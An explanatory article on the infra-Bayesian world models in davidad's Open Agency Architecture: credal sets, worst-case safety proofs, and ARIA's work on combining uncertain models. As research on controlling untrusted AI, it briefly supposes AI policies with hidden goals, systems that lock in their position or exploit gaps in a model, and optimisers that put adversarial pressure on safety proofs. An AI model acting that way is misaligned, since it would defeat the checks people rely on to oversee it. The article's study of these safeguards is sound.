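# Infra-Bayesian World Models in davidad's Open Agency Architecture

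## The proposal and the kind of uncertainty it uses

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a design for getting useful work out of a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system without having to trust it. davidad proposed it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI tools would first write a formal model of the world and a statement of what must not happen in it. Before anyone carried out a plan, an algorithm would have to prove, relative to that model, that the plan keeps the risk low. Nobody can put exact probabilities on everything such a model has to cover, so davidad asked for one that gives a set of probability distributions where the odds are unknown. He called this kind of model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, although he used only part of it.

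davidad is the pen name of David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and who, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, went on to direct and now advises the £59m programme of that name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

### What the architecture was for

In an earlier post, *Threat Model*, davidad asked how people could best build an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without bringing dangers greater than those they already face. The acute risk period is the time when a badly built or badly used AI could cause a catastrophe from which life on Earth would never recover. He thought that ending it probably did not require solving the more familiar problem of aligning an AI with everything good and beautiful in human values. The OAA is therefore a stop-gap. In the discussion under the proposal, davidad agreed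 that humanity would eventually need something like ambitious value learning, and that he would prefer AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents. But he feared that someone would build dangerous AI before that research succeeded.

In the earlier post, davidad also explains why he wants proofs. He assumes that when several possible programs would score equally well in training, training happens to produce the one with the worst consequences for humanity. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and the builders need guarantees about the particular system they have trained, including its behaviour on inputs unlike those in its training.

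The design separates modelling, eliciting, planning and acting. In modelling, AI services draft a world model, a formal, human-auditable description of how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions. People review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. To find errors, some of the services search for sequences of events that the current model permits but that would greatly surprise a human. Eliciting means helping people state what they want, and above all what they want to avoid, in the model's formal language. Some services also test these statements adversarially by looking for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate.

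Planning uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find policies (rules for choosing actions) that do well in the model. A solver picks a compromise between the stakeholders' wishes, and the stakeholders decide by a vote or similar procedure whether to deploy it. When the system acts, a top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and hands concrete tasks to narrow policies that run only briefly. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, gives the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. It traces the name "Open Agency Architecture" (OAA) to Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, because the system is meant to work like an agency made up of many people rather than a single agent. In March 2024 davidad stopped using "OAA" as a proper name, though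 he still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

A system can separate its model from its planning and still be powerful. davidad's example is MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and uses it to plan. He expected that MuZero could still beat the language model GPT-4 at Go. But the OAA depends on a model that humans can understand, and MuZero's model was not trained for that.

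### Four hypotheses

davidad rests the plan on four hypotheses, and two of them name infra-Bayesian objects outright. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can train "a purely descriptive/predictive infra-Bayesian world-model" accurate enough to end the acute risk period, which a group of humans also understands as fully as humans understand existing science. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis concerns the proof. Model checking is the use of an algorithm to establish whether a system meets a formal requirement relative to a model, and davidad's hypothesis is that "a formally verified, infra-Bayesian, symbolic model-checking algorithm" could come to do this for trained policies, soon enough to matter. Clever AI heuristics would speed the checker up but could not make it accept a false proof.

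The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that possible histories have features that humans can understand, such that humanity is very probably safe if all of these features stay near zero, and that some feasible policy can keep them there. Kolly and Segerie use hearing as an example. A person who understands nothing about music can still protect everyone's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that designers can put a time limit on reinforcement learning so that even a high-performing agent does not lock in its own position, for instance with a reward that turns negative after a deadline.

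davidad thought all four plausible, and argued that if any one failed, it would fail detectably before deployment, so that the attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe. This is convincing for model checking, where failure means that no proof appears. It is less so for Deontic Sufficiency. A proof can be perfectly valid for a list of requirements with a gap in it, and the only protection against the gap is that the reviewers and the adversarial services find it first.

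In a Q&A he posted under the proposal, davidad said it had a lot in common with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial AI". He had once objected to Russell that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, because the map is not the territory, but he had since come to think that good enough maps were plausible. He added that they were quite likely possible only if they accounted explicitly for Knightian uncertainty, whereas Russell mostly worked with ordinary Bayesian probability.

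### A bag of balls

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no one assigns a probability, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. An example is a bag of 100 balls about which people know only that between 30 and 50 are red. The draw of a ball involves ordinary risk, but the number of red balls is Knightian. A ticket that pays £1 if the next ball drawn is red therefore has no single expected value. Its expected value ranges from 30p if 30 balls are red to 50p if 50 are.

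A credal set represents this situation by keeping all the candidate distributions together. Formally it is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, here the cases of exactly 30% and exactly 50%. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members: a coin toss between a bag with 30 red balls and a bag with 31 gives red a chance of 30.5%, so that chance belongs in the set as well. The credal set for the bag is thus the whole interval from 0.30 to 0.50. The lower expectation of a quantity f is the smallest expected value that any member of the credal set C gives it:

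L(f) = min over P in C of E_P(f).

The lower expectation of the ticket on red is 30p. A ticket that pays £1 if the ball is *not* red has a lower expectation of 50p, because its worst case is at the other end of the interval, where the bag has 50 red balls. The two lower expectations add up to 80p, although someone who holds both tickets is certain to receive £1. The 20p difference is the width of the interval, and it measures how much is unknown about the bag. A Bayesian who settled on 40 red balls would value the tickets at 40p and 60p, which add up to £1.

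The Bayesian will buy the ticket on red if offered it at 35p. Someone who judges every deal by its lower expectation will neither buy at that price, because the expected loss could be 5p, nor sell at it, because the expected loss could be 15p.

Kolly and Segerie use market prices as an example. An analyst can use the Black-Scholes model, a standard formula for pricing options, and still have to allow for a crash that nobody can assign a probability to. Kolly and Segerie concede that credal sets help with known unknowns but not with possibilities that never occurred to the modellers. For example, if the bag holds only 20 red balls, the floor of 30p is wrong.

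### Why Kosoy and Appel wanted the theory

A problem about learning led Kosoy and Appel to credal sets. A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a prior probability and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. If the true world is among the hypotheses, theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions converge to what actually happens. If the true world is not among them, a case called non-realizability, the guarantees no longer hold without strong extra assumptions, as Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. An agent that is part of the world it studies can hardly avoid this problem, because a perfect model of the world would have to include the agent itself, and perhaps other agents just as complex, and would not fit inside the agent.

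Suppose the world is an endless string of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits as well, say 50–50. In a second interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy pointed out that a wrong guess about the odd bits can stop the learner from converging on the even bits too. Bayesian updating scores each hypothesis on the entire string, so errors about the odd bits can outweigh the evidence from the even ones.

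An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd bits open because it is a set of distributions, in this case all those that give probability one to zeros in the even places. The agent still has a prior, but over such sets. To value a policy, it takes the policy's lower expectation within each set and averages these using the prior. It then picks the policy with the highest result. The agent is therefore pessimistic within each hypothesis but not across hypotheses. This pessimism guarantees that if the true distribution lies in a set, a policy's expected value is at least its lower expectation over that set. Filan asked why one could not average over the set instead. Kosoy answered that any average is again a single distribution, so the original problems return.

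The sets come from imprecise probability, a field that decision theorists and economists had long used, and she did not claim to have invented them. She and Appel added the link to reinforcement learning. They also had to generalise the sets, because credal sets have a defect when an agent learns as it goes.

A second bag shows the defect. It holds 40 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player wins £1 if the ball drawn is yellow, and otherwise wins £1 for guessing correctly whether it is red or black. Before the draw, a plan to guess black is worth 60p whatever the mix, because it wins on all 60 of the black and yellow balls. A plan to guess red could be worth as little as 40p, so the cautious player plans to guess black. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. If the player updates each distribution in the set separately, guessing black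 may have no chance of winning, since there may be no black balls, while guessing red has at least a 40% chance. The player therefore switches to red, even though the original plan had already taken this announcement into account.

The player went wrong by forgetting the yellow branch, in which the very mixes that are bad for black would have paid well. Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to attach two numbers to every distribution: a scale factor, which is the probability it gave to what actually happened, and a constant, which is the expected gain it gave to the branches that did not happen. With b black balls in the bag the scale factor is (40 + b)/100 and the constant is (60 − b)/100. In pounds, the two guesses are then worth

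black: (40 + b)/100 × b/(40 + b) + (60 − b)/100 = 0.60

red: (40 + b)/100 × 40/(40 + b) + (60 − b)/100 = (100 − b)/100.

Black is worth 60p for every b, but red falls to 40p when b is 60, so the original plan does not change. Kosoy and Appel call a set of distributions with these scale factors and constants an infradistribution, provided it meets some technical conditions. A plain credal set is the special case they call "crisp". Kosoy credits the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form.

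### What davidad borrowed

In the first footnote to his proposal, davidad explains that by "infra-Bayesian" he mostly means credal sets. He describes them as a conservative extension of Bayesian probability that adds the ranges of interval arithmetic. He lists Choquet, Dempster and Shafer, Williams, and lastly Kosoy and Appel as having discovered them independently. He was also drawn to them because mathematicians had worked out a canonical way to chain steps that involve both known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. The OAA uses credal sets in its world model. Kolly and Segerie explain that the model has an observation function, which maps a state of the world to what the system can see, and a transition model, which gives a credal set over the possible next states. The policies use ordinary probabilities.

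This kind of planning needs little of the rest of the theory. People write and review the sets, so no agent has to learn from experience which one holds. The checker examines a complete policy before deployment, and Kosoy told Filan that credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. The difficulty with updating may return once the system is running, because davidad's design also includes "an infra-Bayesian form of sensor fusion" to estimate the current state of the world. The proposal does not specify which update rule this would use.

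The line between what davidad borrowed from Kosoy and Appel's work and what he left out is not quite sharp either. The annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, much of which davidad wrote, specifies convex sets of *sub*-probabilities, whose weights may add up to less than one. Sets of this type also appear in the part of Kosoy and Appel's work that davidad explicitly declined to use.

That part is infra-Bayesian physicalism. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel object to the usual picture in which a fixed boundary, which they call Cartesian, divides the agent from its environment, with actions going out and observations coming in. Because the laws of physics do not refer to the agent's camera, a hypothesis about what the camera will show needs "bridge rules" that translate physical quantities into pixels, and these are probably more complicated than the laws themselves. Worse,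 "all pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation, so an agent that favours short descriptions has to take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over the camera changes the laws of physics.

Their solution removes the boundary. A hypothesis jointly describes the physical world and the results of computations, and the agent locates itself by working out where in that world its own source code is running. The agent assigns value to the computations the universe carries out instead of to physical states as such.

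davidad found this direction philosophically promising, and likely to be necessary for a full solution to alignment. For a stop-gap he had two objections. The first was that policies built this way would fail conservative safety requirements because of "unscoped consequentialism and situated awareness": they would pursue outcomes without limits of place or time, and would reason about themselves as programs running on particular machines in the world. For a system that people want to confine to a bounded task, both are liabilities. The second objection was cost. Doing physicalism properly is probably harder computationally than specifying a Cartesian boundary and writing out the bridge rules.

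So the OAA keeps the boundary that Kosoy and Appel wanted to remove. Their towel example counts most against a learner that ranks hypotheses by simplicity without supervision. In the OAA, a human reviewer would remove a clause that made physics depend on a camera. But someone still has to write the bridge rules, which specify how each sensor and motor connects to the physics in the model, and decide how wide the credal set should be where that connection is uncertain.

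## How a worst-case safety guarantee would be computed

A proof that a plan is safe in a model doesn't show that the plan is safe in the real world if the model is wrong. davidad once raised this objection with Stuart Russell, and davidad's own answer is to prove the same property for every model in a set. If the set contains the true probabilities, the bound holds in the real world, even if nobody knows which model is the true one.

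Kolly and Segerie ask for slightly less, namely a set large enough that reality is not too far from it. The acceptable distance depends on the length of the plan. Suppose that at every step some member of the set gives each event a probability within δ of the true one. Over n steps, the proven bound can then be wrong by up to nδ. An error of 0.1 percentage points per step adds up to at most 0.2 points over two steps, but over a thousand steps it can reach 100 points, which leaves no guarantee.

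Russell had looked at probability logics in the style of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which davidad considers similar in some ways to credal sets. Russell and davidad differ over how to bring in human values. Russell's proposals have the machine infer what people want from what they do, while davidad would have people state what they want in a dialogue tied to a representation of their preferences that they can read in full.

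### Why a set and not a prior

A Bayesian would put a prior over the models and prove the property for the weighted average. In his programme thesis for ARIA, davidad objects that some of the spaces of possibilities a world model must cover have no probability measure attached to them. Some lack even a canonical measure of size that could be used to define a uniform distribution. The choice of uniform prior can be arbitrary even in simple cases. If engineers know only that a square plate is at most one metre wide, a uniform prior over its width gives a 50% chance that it is narrower than half a metre, while a uniform prior over its area gives 25%. For a space such as all the ways a rival firm might respond to a plan, it is hard to say what "uniform" would mean.

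Rival scientific theories raise the same difficulty. With a credal set, modellers can include two such theories without assigning, say, 70% of the weight to one of them. Kolly and Segerie consider this a practical advantage because it removes a subjective step from a process that davidad wants to automate.

The set still gives no protection against possibilities that nobody thought to include. ARIA's thesis describes two partial defences. While the system runs, software would compare incoming data with the model, especially the assumptions on which the safety proof relies. A backup policy, less good at the task but provably safe in a wider range of situations, would take over when the checker cannot verify the main policy. Both defences work only if the discrepancy between the data and the model appears before harm occurs.

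A very capable AI might also work out from the data that the real dynamics differ from the best theory in the model, and exploit the difference. davidad expected few gaps of this kind, because he thought existing data leave most open questions in physics undecided, even for a reasoner with vastly more computing power than anyone has now.

### Working backwards from the last step

For each state s and action a, the world model gives a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state. A policy π picks the action π(s). Let W_n(s) be the lowest probability, over everything the model permits, of avoiding all unsafe states for the next n steps. In an unsafe state W is 0. In a safe state with no steps left, W is 1. In a safe state with n steps left,

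W_n(s) = min over P in T(s, π(s)) of Σ P(s′) W_{n−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The right-hand side is the lower expectation of the safety that remains after the next step. The checker starts with the last step, where the answer is known, and works back to the first. A specification that allows at most a 5% chance of harm holds if W_n(s) is at least 0.95 for every plausible starting state. ARIA's thesis stresses the word "every", because an ordinary evaluation tries only a finite list of inputs.

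To find a policy instead of checking one, a planner picks the best action at each step:

W_n(s) = max over a of min over P in T(s, a) of Σ P(s′) W_{n−1}(s′).

This is a robust Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, a standard planning tool, is the special case in which each credal set has a single member, so no minimum is needed. The minimum is often easy to compute. An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so if the set has finitely many corners, the minimum always occurs at one of them, and the checker only needs to evaluate the corners.

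The equations assume that the policy has access to the state. In the OAA it receives only observations, and Kolly and Segerie describe a policy whose input is the whole history of observations and past actions. A checker can handle this by treating the policy's memory as part of the state. The calculation is then the same, but with far more states.

### Two actions

Suppose a machine can do a job by action A or action B, and has to act twice. Engineers know little about A, so they can only put its chance of causing a fault between 0 and 3% each time. They have tested B thoroughly and put its chance between 1.8% and 2%. The specification allows at most a 5% chance of a fault over the two steps.

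| Plan | Fault probability per step | Two-step risk at the midpoint | Two-step risk in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 0 to 3% | 1 − 0.985² ≈ 3.0% | 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9% |
| B twice | 1.8% to 2% | 1 − 0.981² ≈ 3.8% | 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0% |

A planner that replaces each range with its midpoint approves both plans and prefers A. The worst-case calculation rejects A and approves B.

If A's true fault rate is 1%, using it twice carries a risk of only 2.0%, and the engineers' caution has led them to reject the safer plan. If further tests bring A's upper limit down to 2.5%, the worst case for using it twice falls to 4.9% and that plan passes. A plan that uses A once and B once already passes, since its worst case is also 4.9% (1 − 0.97 × 0.98).

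### Tightening the bound

The backward calculation chooses the worst case separately at each step. This makes no difference for A and B, because the highest fault rate is the worst one both times, but in other problems it makes the bound too pessimistic. For example, suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads p, between 0.4 and 0.6, and a plan fails if the first toss is heads and the second is tails. The checker uses 0.6 for the chance of heads on the first toss and 0.6 for the chance of tails on the second, which gives a bound of 36% on the chance of failure. No single coin can have both of those chances, and the true maximum chance of failure, p(1 − p), is 25%.

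A method called branch and bound can close the gap. The checker cuts the range of p in two and computes a bound for each half. For p between 0.4 and 0.5, the chance of heads is at most 0.5 and the chance of tails is at most 0.6, so the bound is their product, 30%. The other half has the same bound. With four pieces the largest bound is 27.5%, and further cuts bring it as close to 25% as needed. If the specification allows 30%, the checker can stop after the first cut.

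In davidad's proposal, AI heuristics choose which piece to cut next and where. Bad choices can take up nearly all the computing time in a large problem, but they cannot push a bound below the true value. He adds that suggesting cuts would be a "pretty ineffectual" channel for AI systems trying to coordinate with one another or gain power in the world.

The same technique would help during training. In davidad's design, a verified simulator supplies "pessimized rollouts", which are simulated runs of the policy through the model with the unknowns set to make the current policy go wrong. The policy therefore learns from the kind of case that would later make it fail the check. This resembles adversarial training, where developers train a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, but here a certified branch-and-bound algorithm gives formal guarantees about the search.

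The final check covers the entire neural network, including the parts no human can interpret, and does not depend on any theory of why a trained system might misbehave. If a policy has learned a hidden goal that would lead it to break the specification somewhere in the model, no valid proof exists.

ARIA's thesis allows a black-box AI to search for a proof, provided that it also produces a certificate, which is evidence that can be checked by a program simple enough to verify by hand. Trusting the proof therefore doesn't require trusting the AI. A typical certificate would establish that if a condition holds for part of the system at one time, the probability of some later condition lies within a given range.

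In a revised version of the thesis, davidad also accepted weaker evidence, such as an adversarial search for the worst way to resolve the unknowns, combined with estimated probabilities. Such a search can miss the worst case. If it had tried only fault rates up to 2% for action A, it would have given a risk of 4.0%, and the plan would have passed. A sound upper bound with a certificate rules out this mistake and remains the most demanding option in the thesis.

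### Whether caution forbids everything

The calculation uses the worst expected value across a set of probability distributions, not the worst possible outcome. This is partly why the planner can still act even though almost any plan could go wrong. A planner that looked only at the worst outcome would reject action B because B can cause a fault. The robust calculation approves B because its chance of a fault is low under every distribution in the set.

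This does not help where the modellers leave something completely open. Readers raised this problem with Kosoy and Appel, using the example of a gambler choosing between slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling. If the meteor kills the gambler whatever he does, every choice gets the same score in that case, so the meteor doesn't affect the comparison. But one reader pointed out that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if the gambler is about to die, and that a worst-case planner would spend a lot of time on those.

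The reply was that the reader is right about a planner with only Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, but that an infra-Bayesian agent also assigns ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses. Suppose gambling is worth 1 without the meteor and 0 with it, and saying goodbye is worth 0.1 either way. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the agent says goodbye, because the worst case is worth 0.1 for goodbyes and 0 for gambling. If the agent instead gives 95% to a hypothesis on which there is no meteor and 5% to one on which anything may happen, gambling is worth 0.95, so it gambles. It would still take a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice, such as phoning its parents.

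The same arithmetic applies to the worry that a pessimistic agent would burn up energy to keep it from an imagined enemy. The agent would do so only if the expected gain under the hostile hypothesis outweighed the expected loss under the normal one.

The OAA can use only part of this reply. Its modellers can assign meteors an ordinary probability, or at least a range, and leave only the remaining uncertainty open. But the OAA both ranks plans and tests them against a fixed risk limit. A 5% chance of a disaster that no plan can prevent doesn't change the ranking, but it uses up all of a 5% limit, so every plan fails the test.

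ARIA's thesis gives an example of a specification that avoids this. It limits the probability that the AI harms someone who, with the unknowns settled in the same way, would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Harm from a meteor that would have struck anyway does not count. davidad's original proposal had a similar rule for an initial period in which the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, counting only the difference made by the system's own actions. The weakness of such a rule is that a system could stand by during a preventable disaster and still meet the specification.

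Another of Kosoy and Appel's readers objected that human risk aversion looks nothing like literal worst-case reasoning. One mathematical reply is that a very broad class of cautious ways to value gambles is equivalent to taking the worst case over some infradistribution. This did not fully satisfy the reader, because an infradistribution chosen to reproduce someone's caution need not describe the world. For example, someone who suspects that a sequence of bits leans slightly towards 1 might make a small bet on a 1, whereas an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the bits would not bet at all.

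In the OAA, this is a reason to keep uncertainty about the world separate from tolerance for risk. Using a plain credal set means claiming that the true distribution is inside it, and reviewers can debate that claim on scientific grounds. The limit in the specification should reflect how much risk they are willing to accept.

The ARIA thesis also points to a less pessimistic decision rule, the minimax weighted expected regret of Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung. Regret is how much worse an action does than the best available action under a given distribution. Each distribution has a weight between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is, and the rule picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Under a distribution in which nothing the agent does matters, every action has zero regret, so the unavoidable meteor again doesn't affect the choice.

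The rule can give a different answer from the worst-case test. Suppose there are two possibilities for the machine. In the first, A's fault rate is 3% and B's is 1.8%, so using A twice carries 2.3 percentage points more risk than using B twice. In the second, A never fails and B's fault rate is 2%, so using B twice carries 4.0 points more risk than using A twice. With equal weights the rule picks A, although A fails the specification. If the second possibility gets half the weight of the first, B's weighted regret drops to 2.0 points and the rule picks B. Regret therefore looks better suited to choosing among plans that have already passed than to deciding which ones pass. davidad lists regret calculations among the operations a specification language would need, along with probability bounds and adversarial minimisation.

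### Strawberries on a plate

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, restated the idea in a comment on davidad's proposal. He used a standard thought experiment in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate without having any other large effect on the world. The strawberries must be identical cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule. The goal is modest, but achieving it requires very powerful technology.

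In Soares's version, people make an enormous effort to build a model they can understand, with levels ranging from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They interpret it conservatively, as a convex set of models. They can then write a logical statement that a policy produces the strawberries, and no other high-level effect, with fairly high probability in every model in the set. A capable but untrusted system searches for a policy and a proof that it satisfies the statement.

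The guarantee depends on the width of the set. The set has to be wide enough that for any harmful plan, some model in it shows the harm at the level people care about, so that the plan fails in the worst case. It also has to keep enough ordinary probability for some useful plan to pass. A plan should not have to be safe under every motion of molecules that physics allows, however improbable. If the engineers had put A's fault rate between 1% and 2% when it was 3%, the set would have been too narrow, and A would have passed with a computed worst case of 4.0% and a true risk of 5.9%. If they had been as unsure about B as about A, the set would have been too wide for either action to pass, and the machine would have done nothing.

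*shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* linked to this comment as a critique, but Soares wrote that he was only trying to restate the idea, not defending it. He did mention what he called obvious difficulties, namely that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a very general AI, and that anything that can find it also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The fault rates of A and B stay the same however hard anyone searches for a plan. But a powerful optimiser searches an enormous number of plans, and any plan whose harm the models fail to show will look as good as a harmless one.

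Soares told davidad that the plan depends heavily on the claim that sets of the right width exist. If they do, he argued, a much smaller example should exist too, perhaps a toy problem in which it is easy to see that only unusually mild policies satisfy the theorem. Those policies would neither keep pushing for improvement nor stop at the first result that is good enough. By Soares's account, davidad agreed that such an example should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate.

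## Combining many uncertain models, and what ARIA did with the idea

The calculations so far assume somebody has already written a credal set for every state and action. For a large world model, that would take many people, and their work would have to fit together. In ARIA's 2024 programme thesis, davidad gives the example of a power grid and an epidemic. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a vaccine project changes the epidemic, so grid engineers, epidemiologists and project planners would each write a part of the model that affects another part. Each group would also use its own mathematics. The thesis lists about twenty kinds of model that davidad wanted to express in one language, from differential equations to large language models.

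The parts also differ in their uncertainty. Epidemiologists may have reliable probabilities for how fast a disease spreads, while engineers may know only a range for how often a transformer fails. A program that schedules repairs may sometimes run forever. Anyone who links these parts needs a rule for working out the uncertainty of the combined result, and davidad wanted one that handles Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad".

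In this setting, a monad is a rule for chaining uncertain steps into another uncertain step of the same kind. Adding a step that does nothing must not change the result, and a chain of three steps must give the same result whether the first two or the last two are joined first. With ordinary probability, the rule finds the chance of a final outcome by multiplying the probability of each first outcome by the probability that the final outcome follows it, then adding the products.

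### Chance, choice and programs that never finish

davidad found a rule that covers all three kinds of uncertainty in Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli's *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (2020), a paper on the theory of programming languages. It uses subprobability distributions, in which any weight missing from a total of one is the probability that no outcome ever arrives. For example, a valve controller that opens the valve 99% of the time and otherwise hangs has a weight of 0.99 on "open" and no other weight.

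An uncertain step gives a closed convex set of these distributions. The set must also be downward-closed, which means that if it contains a distribution, it contains every distribution with smaller weights. The controller's set therefore has every weight on "open" from 0 to 0.99. To chain two steps, take any member P of the first set and, for each outcome x, any member Q_x of the set that follows x. The combined set consists of all the mixtures

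Σ P(x) Q_x.

Mio and colleagues also study a harsher treatment of programs that hang, based on what they call the black-hole axiom. Under this axiom, a step with any chance of hanging counts as one that always hangs, so the valve controller would be equivalent to one that never opens the valve. The rule davidad wanted drops the black-hole axiom and keeps a milder one, under which adding "or it may hang" to a list of unknown possibilities changes nothing.

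This suits upper bounds on harm. Lowering a weight never raises the largest probability of harm, so "at most a 5% chance of flooding" means the same as before. But every set now includes the case where nothing ever happens, so the smallest probability of any outcome is 0. Nobody could use these sets alone to prove that a patient has at least a 95% chance of receiving a drug. And if hanging is itself dangerous, the modellers have to include a clock that records a missed deadline as a separate outcome.

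Kosoy and Appel independently arrived at much the same sets in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of their theory that davidad left out of the OAA. They called the sets "homogeneous ultracontributions". Under the heading "Epistemic conservatism", the thesis calls for research to unify the two versions and extend them to systems that combine continuous motion with random jumps. Mio and colleagues' distributions have only finitely many outcomes, but an aircraft can be in infinitely many positions.

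### When the order changes the answer

The main obstacle is that the order of the steps matters even when it shouldn't. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an adversary picks heads or tails. If the adversary picks first, the pick matches the coin with probability 1/2. If the adversary picks after seeing the coin, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. The chaining rule gives a different answer for each order because it allows a different Q_x for every outcome x that came before.

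Both answers are correct for an adversary, but the second is wrong for an unknown fact. Suppose a repair crew tosses a coin to decide whether to bring tools for steel or plastic pipe, and nobody knows which kind is in the ground. The crew brings the wrong tools with probability 1/2. But if the model lists the toss before the pipe, the rule lets the pipe's material depend on the toss, and the upper bound on that probability rises to 1. A specification that allows a 60% chance of the wrong tools would pass or fail depending on which team's file came first.

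A rule is commutative if swapping independent steps never changes the result. Liell-Cock and Staton's *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) includes a short derivation, already known to specialists, that explains why commutativity is hard to get. Write F(t, u) for a fair coin toss between t and u, and K(t, u) for a Knightian choice between them. Suppose that choosing between two identical things has no effect, that the order in which one lists the two options doesn't matter, and that independent steps can swap places. Then

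K(t, u) = F(K(t, u), K(t, u))

= F(K(t, u), K(u, t))

= K(F(t, u), F(u, t))

= K(F(t, u), F(t, u))

= F(t, u).

A complete unknown has turned into a fair coin, and the Knightian uncertainty has disappeared. No rule for chaining chance and unknowns can therefore satisfy all of these laws, and the usual rule for convex sets violates the swap law.

Reusing an unknown causes a related problem. If a coin's bias p is fixed but completely unknown, two tosses differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If the bias may change between tosses, that probability can be as high as 1. Treating two unknowns as one can let an unsafe plan through, while treating one unknown as two only makes an upper limit on risk too cautious, as in the earlier coin example.

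### Naming the unknowns

ARIA held a workshop in December 2023, before the programme started. According to the thesis, the participants found the lack of commutativity "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming" and asked whether naming the unknowns would help. Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton of the University of Oxford, partly funded by Safeguarded AI, showed that it does. They thank davidad, Appel and Kosoy, among others, for discussions at ARIA's workshops.

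In their main example, a fair coin lands heads or tails. After heads, an unknown choice decides between red and green, and after tails, between red and blue. If the same unknown settles both cases, the extremes are that red is certain or that green and blue are equally likely. With two separate unknowns, red and green can also be equally likely, as can red and blue. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) assign scores of 10 to green, −10 to blue and 0 to red. The expected score is exactly 0 with one unknown, but can be anywhere from −5 to 5 with two.

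A language without names cannot distinguish these programs if it also obeys the usual laws for swapping steps and rearranging "if" statements. Those laws let a programmer move a choice from before the coin toss into both branches after it. The program then contains two choices, and without names nothing shows that they were originally one. If both are named a1, the program still shows that they are the same choice.

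A program with k named yes-or-no unknowns is a list of 2^k ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of settling the unknowns. Its credal set consists of all mixtures of these distributions. When programmers join two programs, they have to keep the two sets of names distinct, and the new program carries both sets. Mathematicians call this structure a graded monad because each step has a label, or grade, which here lists its unknowns. It is commutative because the unknowns are settled the same way throughout the program, whatever happens as it runs.

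Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the resulting bounds are never wider than those from the usual rule for convex sets. They also prove that if the system treated any more programs as equal, it would either confuse different credal sets or no longer let programs be combined freely.

The narrower bounds are valid only if the names match what the adversary can see. If the adversary sees the coin, the modeller needs one name for the choice after heads and another for the choice after tails, and the bounds return to the full range from 0 to 1. Using a single name assumes that the adversary can't react to the coin. Reviewers of a world model would have to check such assumptions as carefully as the width of each credal set.

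The coin of fixed but unknown bias also needs care, because a name stands for a single draw, not a coin that can be tossed again. If both tosses use the same name, they always agree, and if they use different names, they could always differ. To get the correct limit of 1/2, the modeller has to name the choice of bias and then toss an ordinary coin with that bias twice.

Even then, letting the unknown select between only the two ends of the range of biases is enough for a single toss but not for two. The 2026 paper uses only the two ends for such coins. For the earlier coin, with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6, both ends give a 24% chance of heads followed by tails, just short of the true maximum of 25%. The modeller would have to add 0.5 to the list of possible biases to get the correct upper limit.

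The 2024 paper covers finitely many outcomes. It does not yet cover programs that can keep making new Knightian choices without limit, or programs that never finish, and leaves both to later work. It therefore combines two of the three kinds of uncertainty in davidad's question.

Two later ARIA-supported papers build on it. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) turns a version of the model into diagrams in which extra wires carry the unknowns. It gives a complete set of rules for transforming any diagram into any other with the same meaning. It also uses the extra wires to represent interventions in causal models, a link of the kind the workshop participants had hoped for.

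Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper presents a working programming language, implemented in about 1,200 lines of code. If a programmer joins two parts that use the same name, the compiler rejects the program. In one example, a robot reaches its goal only if both of its two moves succeed. Each move succeeds with a probability between 60% and 90%, so the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 36% and 81%.

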